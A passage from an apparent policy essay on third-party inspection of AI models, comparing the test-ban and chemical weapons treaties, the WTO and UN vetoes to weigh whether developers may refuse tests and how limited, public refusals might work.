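6. **After the test.** The developer has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and point out secrets. The engineer decides what to remove, and the report includes the developer's comments and says what access it refused.

The last step follows the test-ban treaty, which gives an inspected state 48 hours to comment on a draft report and say what shouldn't circulate. The head of the organisation must accept the state's changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments, but the state can't stop the report.

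In this example the developer gets much of the protection it wants. The weights never leave its premises, the architecture stays hidden, and the engineer could have postponed the test if the enclave had a known flaw. But the developer can't use a reasonable worry about theft to block the test entirely. If it still refuses on day 15, the rules can't make it load the model. The public can then only keep the untested model off the market, which does little if the danger comes from the company's own use of it.

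A developer that wanted to escape the scheme would probably target a step before the individual test. It might not register the model, register a weaker version, or lobby for a higher score on the routine test or a delay in appointing the board. The WTO's experience suggests that appointments deserve as much care as the vote, so the law should name someone outside the industry to fill any seat still empty after a short deadline.

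### Would anyone join without a veto?

Parties may decline to join a scheme that doesn't let them refuse inspections. Khrushchev had offered up to three inspections a year, but by July 1963 he would not accept even one, and the test ban he agreed to required none. The victorious powers of 1945 insisted on vetoes in the Security Council, and it is hard to imagine the United States or the Soviet Union joining the UN without them. A scheme that allows vetoes but includes every important party may be worth more than a stricter one that important parties won't join.

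More than 190 states have joined the chemical weapons treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, even though none has a formal veto over a challenge inspection. But they may have accepted this rule because they expected other states to request such inspections rarely. Nobody knows how many would have stayed if inspectors had arrived every month, and the American law of 1998 suggests that the United States, at least, wanted a way to avoid the rule.

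Countries also accept strict rules when membership brings something they want. WTO members gave up the power to block panels as part of a deal that opened foreign markets to their exports. Daley suggests that an AI agreement could punish violations in steps, from closer inspection to suspending access to the other side's market. This would work only between countries that trade enough for the loss of market access to matter.

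He also describes a case where no voting rule would help. If a country expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it gains little from an agreement that gives its rivals warning of what it is doing. Offering it a veto might persuade it to sign, but it would then veto any inspection that threatened the lead, and the other members would learn very little.

The objection is weaker for companies, because a government can make joining compulsory. A developer that wants to sell in the European Union can't opt out of the AI Act's access powers. It could leave the market, but it would lose far more by doing so than by declining an evaluator's invitation.

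One compromise would be to limit refusals, perhaps by letting each party turn away one inspection a year without giving a reason, provided the refusal was public. An honest developer could protect its most sensitive project, while one with violations at several sites would soon run out of refusals. A developer hiding a single violation could still refuse the inspection that would reveal it, so inspectors would need to be able to return the following month.
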